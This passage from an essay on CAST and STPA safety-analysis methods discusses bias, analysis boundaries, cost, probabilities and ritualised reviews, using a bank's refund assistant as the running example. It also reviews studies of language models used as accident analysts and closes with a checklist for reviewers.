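Investigators always know the outcome of the accident they are analysing, and Appicharla distinguishes two biases that result. Hindsight bias makes people exaggerate what others could have foreseen, and outcome bias makes them judge a decision by its result. CAST investigators try to counter both by asking why an action made sense at the time. This helps, but they still choose which decisions to ask about knowing which ones mattered. Appicharla also thinks Leveson overemphasises hindsight and so risks neglecting other biases.

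To test whether carelessness explains the decision, the bank could describe the situation on 28 February to policy managers at other companies who don't know what happened next, and ask what they would do with the old document. If most of them would also leave it in the store, carelessness is a poor explanation.

Critics of event chains complain that the root cause is wherever the investigator stopped. The complaint partly applies to CAST too, because an investigator can always add another controller: the bank's managers, then its regulator, then the parliament that wrote the regulator's rules. Barroso lists some of the reasons why people stop at a particular event: it is familiar, it explains the incident simply, somebody can do something about it, there is no more information, or it is politically convenient. Only being able to do something about the event is a good reason to stop, though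 a lack of information may be unavoidable.

The defence of CAST is that it does not need a first cause. An analysis that stops early omits some contributing factors, but it does not treat the last one it found as *the* cause. A workable rule is to stop when going one level higher would no longer change a recommendation, and to record where the analysis stopped.

STPA has a similar problem. An analyst can work through every type of unsafe control action for every arrow on the diagram, but if an arrow is missing, the analysis also omits everything that follows from it. This is a safer claim than the one in Klein (2025), which describes STPA's output as a comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss.

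This makes the boundary of the diagram very important. The bank's own CAST diagram left out refunds that staff paid by hand, which would have hidden the double payments that STPA later found. Barroso's control structure leaves out the company's leaders, although Barroso points out that they could have overridden the failed evaluation and published the dataset even if the specialists had caught the misnamed cities.

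Every method has a boundary, and a control structure diagram at least shows where it is. A reviewer can use the diagram to ask who else could have prevented the loss. This is harder with a written narrative, where a missing person leaves no visible gap. Another objection, from Stanton and colleagues, is that the diagram assumes a hierarchy, although organisations are not always arranged in one. The bank and its supplier, for example, constrain each other through a contract, and neither is in charge.

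### The cost of doing it properly

STPA produces a lot of documentation, even for a small system. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, consider a system with 20 control actions. Four types of error for each action give up to 80 unsafe control actions, and four classes of scenario for each of those give up to 320 loss scenarios. If each scenario took an analyst 15 minutes, the last step alone would take 80 hours.

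The skill also takes a long time to learn. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes several years of attempts to teach it. In an early two-day workshop, seven participants drew control structures for seven different systems and had particular trouble deciding how much detail to include. Registration for a later three-day workshop filled within a few days, but only about half of those registered attended, and most attendees did not go on to analyse their own systems. Google's figure of "engineer-weeks" probably leaves out most of this training time, so a company without experienced analysts should expect its first attempt to take more work.

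But an incomplete analysis can still be useful. Holthaus shows a four-box diagram that revealed a controller without enough information for its decisions. The bank could begin with a diagram of that size, then write out full scenarios only for the control actions that could cause large or irreversible losses.

### The dispute over probabilities

Suppose the bank does end up with 320 scenarios and enough money to deal with 20. Supporters of quantified risk assessment would ask how it intends to choose. It needs some idea of how often each scenario would occur and how much harm it would do, and if the report doesn't supply estimates, managers will rely on private guesses that nobody can check. A written estimate can be compared with what happens. If the analysts predict one double refund a month and the payment tool rejects thirty, they learn that their estimate was far too low.

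Leveson's case against probabilities follows from her account of accidents. In the chemical reactor accident no part failed, so an analyst would have had no failure rate to put into a fault tree. The danger came from a requirement that nobody had thought through, and analysts have no sensible way to look up how often that happens. A low probability can also lead them to stop investigating too soon.

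Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy). Organisations often multiply the probabilities of several component failures, each assumed to be low, and ignore the tiny result. The individual probabilities may come from the manufacturer and assume proper maintenance. Kroll and colleagues think this practice gives a false sense of control.

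Each side is right about a different task. Probabilities are little help in discovering scenarios, and a total probability for the whole system implicitly assigns zero to every undiscovered one. They are much more useful for choosing between scenarios already found, especially when the bank can measure those probabilities, as it can for decimal-point errors.

The bank often doesn't need a precise estimate of how often a failure would happen. A repair that costs C a year and prevents a loss of L pays for itself if the loss would otherwise happen more than C ÷ L times a year. For example, a date check that costs €10,000 a year is worthwhile if failures like the one in March, which would cost €108,000 each, would otherwise happen more than once in about eleven years. A bank that changes its fee policies several times a year can judge with some confidence whether they would.

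Break-even calculations stop working for rare disasters. If a safeguard costs €50,000 a year and prevents a leak that would cost €50 million, it breaks even by preventing one leak every thousand years. Nobody has the data to say whether leaks would happen more or less often than that. In such cases it is better to judge the controls themselves, as Leveson does.

### When the analysis becomes a ritual

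Kroll and colleagues criticise "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", activities that organisations carry out without considering how they lead to safer outcomes. Their examples are audits and documentation that focus on the model. Drawing a control structure can become a ritual too. A board may find a long report full of diagrams more reassuring than a short one, but neither report changes how the bank pays refunds.

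One of their examples shows how sound evidence can mislead when people apply it to a different system. Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. But it worked differently in the airliner, in important ways that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. The bank would repeat the mistake on a smaller scale if it offered its STPA of refunds as evidence that the assistant was ready to handle loans.

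The best protection is for a reviewer to check the findings by trying to violate a few of the report's constraints in a test copy of the system.

### Language models as analysts

A language model can fill in 320 boxes in minutes, so using one is an obvious way to reduce the work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's braking system from the *STPA Handbook*, along with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated the results.

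| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which only about half of the outputs, or fewer, were correct. Their own figure of 98 per cent for loss scenarios looks too high. The prompt included hazards that the handbook had used for other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those hazards. The raters accepted all 22 as correct and useful, including one about a communication error on a satellite, which has no bearing on an aircraft's brakes. In another scenario, the cause was a structural failure of the wing, but STPA is supposed to go beyond explanations based on broken parts. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may have seen the handbook's examples in training.

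The ratings measure how many of the suggestions were acceptable, but not how many important scenarios the model left out, which matters more to a bank that wants to use the list.

Fowler, de Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025), in *Air Accident Analysis with AI*, give a better idea of what a model omits. They had ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model, analyse the 1990 accident on British Airways flight 5390, in which a cockpit window fitted with the wrong bolts blew out, and checked its answers against the official report and a television documentary. The model followed the steps of CAST and wrote plausible text, but its first control structure included only the maintenance technicians and their procedures. When asked, it added the airline's quality control and the aviation authority, but it still left out air traffic control. On the third attempt it included air traffic control but put it under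 the crew's command. It also gave a wrong part number, which is a serious mistake because the accident began with the use of wrong parts.

Fowler and colleagues accepted the model's 13 safety constraints without changes, although several, such as "Periodic refresher training", are closer to the weak recommendations that investigators should avoid. The accident was also more than thirty years old and well documented online. The researchers could see what was missing because they already knew the answer, but investigators of a new accident would not know it.

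More recent tools are designed to prevent omissions. The one in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* creates an empty entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of error, and the model has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. Automatic checks then look for faults such as vague wording and references to unverified standards. This should stop the model from skipping an entry, but the model also draws the control structure, and any controller it leaves out gets no entries.

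The results can also be unstable. In an early experiment with that tool, coverage of the hazards of AI-assisted analysis appeared to jump to 100 per cent, but the jump disappeared when the researchers repeated the work with fixed settings. They also had a language model judge the outputs, and its agreement with their automatic text scanner was only 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

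Current models are much more capable than GPT-4o or ChatGPT 3.5 and would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The bank can test this by giving a model a description of the refund assistant as it was in February, without saying what happened next, and checking whether its scenarios include an outdated policy. It should do the same with other incidents that never became public. In real analyses, staff should finish their own list before they read the model's, so that its suggestions add to their ideas without replacing them.

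### A checklist for reviewers

| What to check | The failing behind it |
|---|---|
| Trace several factual statements back to a log, a document or an interview | Stanton and colleagues treated a lit road as unlit |
| Look for people outside the diagram who could have changed the outcome | Barroso left out the leaders who could override an evaluation |
| Find out where the analysts stopped, and whether going one level higher would change a recommendation | Investigators tend to stop at familiar or convenient causes |
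| Judge each decision by what people knew when they made it | Knowing the outcome makes a mistake look obvious |
| Check that the analysis covers the response as well as the original fault | The root-cause analysis of the misnamed cities did not explain the slow withdrawal |
| Have a second team repeat part of the work and count the overlap | Most methods have little evidence of reliability |
| Find the source of every probability, and list what the total leaves out | Multiplying assumed failure rates gives a false sense of control |
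| Confirm that the analysis describes the current system and its current use | Boeing relied on a subsystem's record in a different aircraft |
| Try to violate a few of the constraints in a test copy | A detailed report can become a ritual |
| Verify every name and number that a language model supplied, and have a person look for missing controllers | ChatGPT gave Fowler and colleagues a wrong part number and left out air traffic control |
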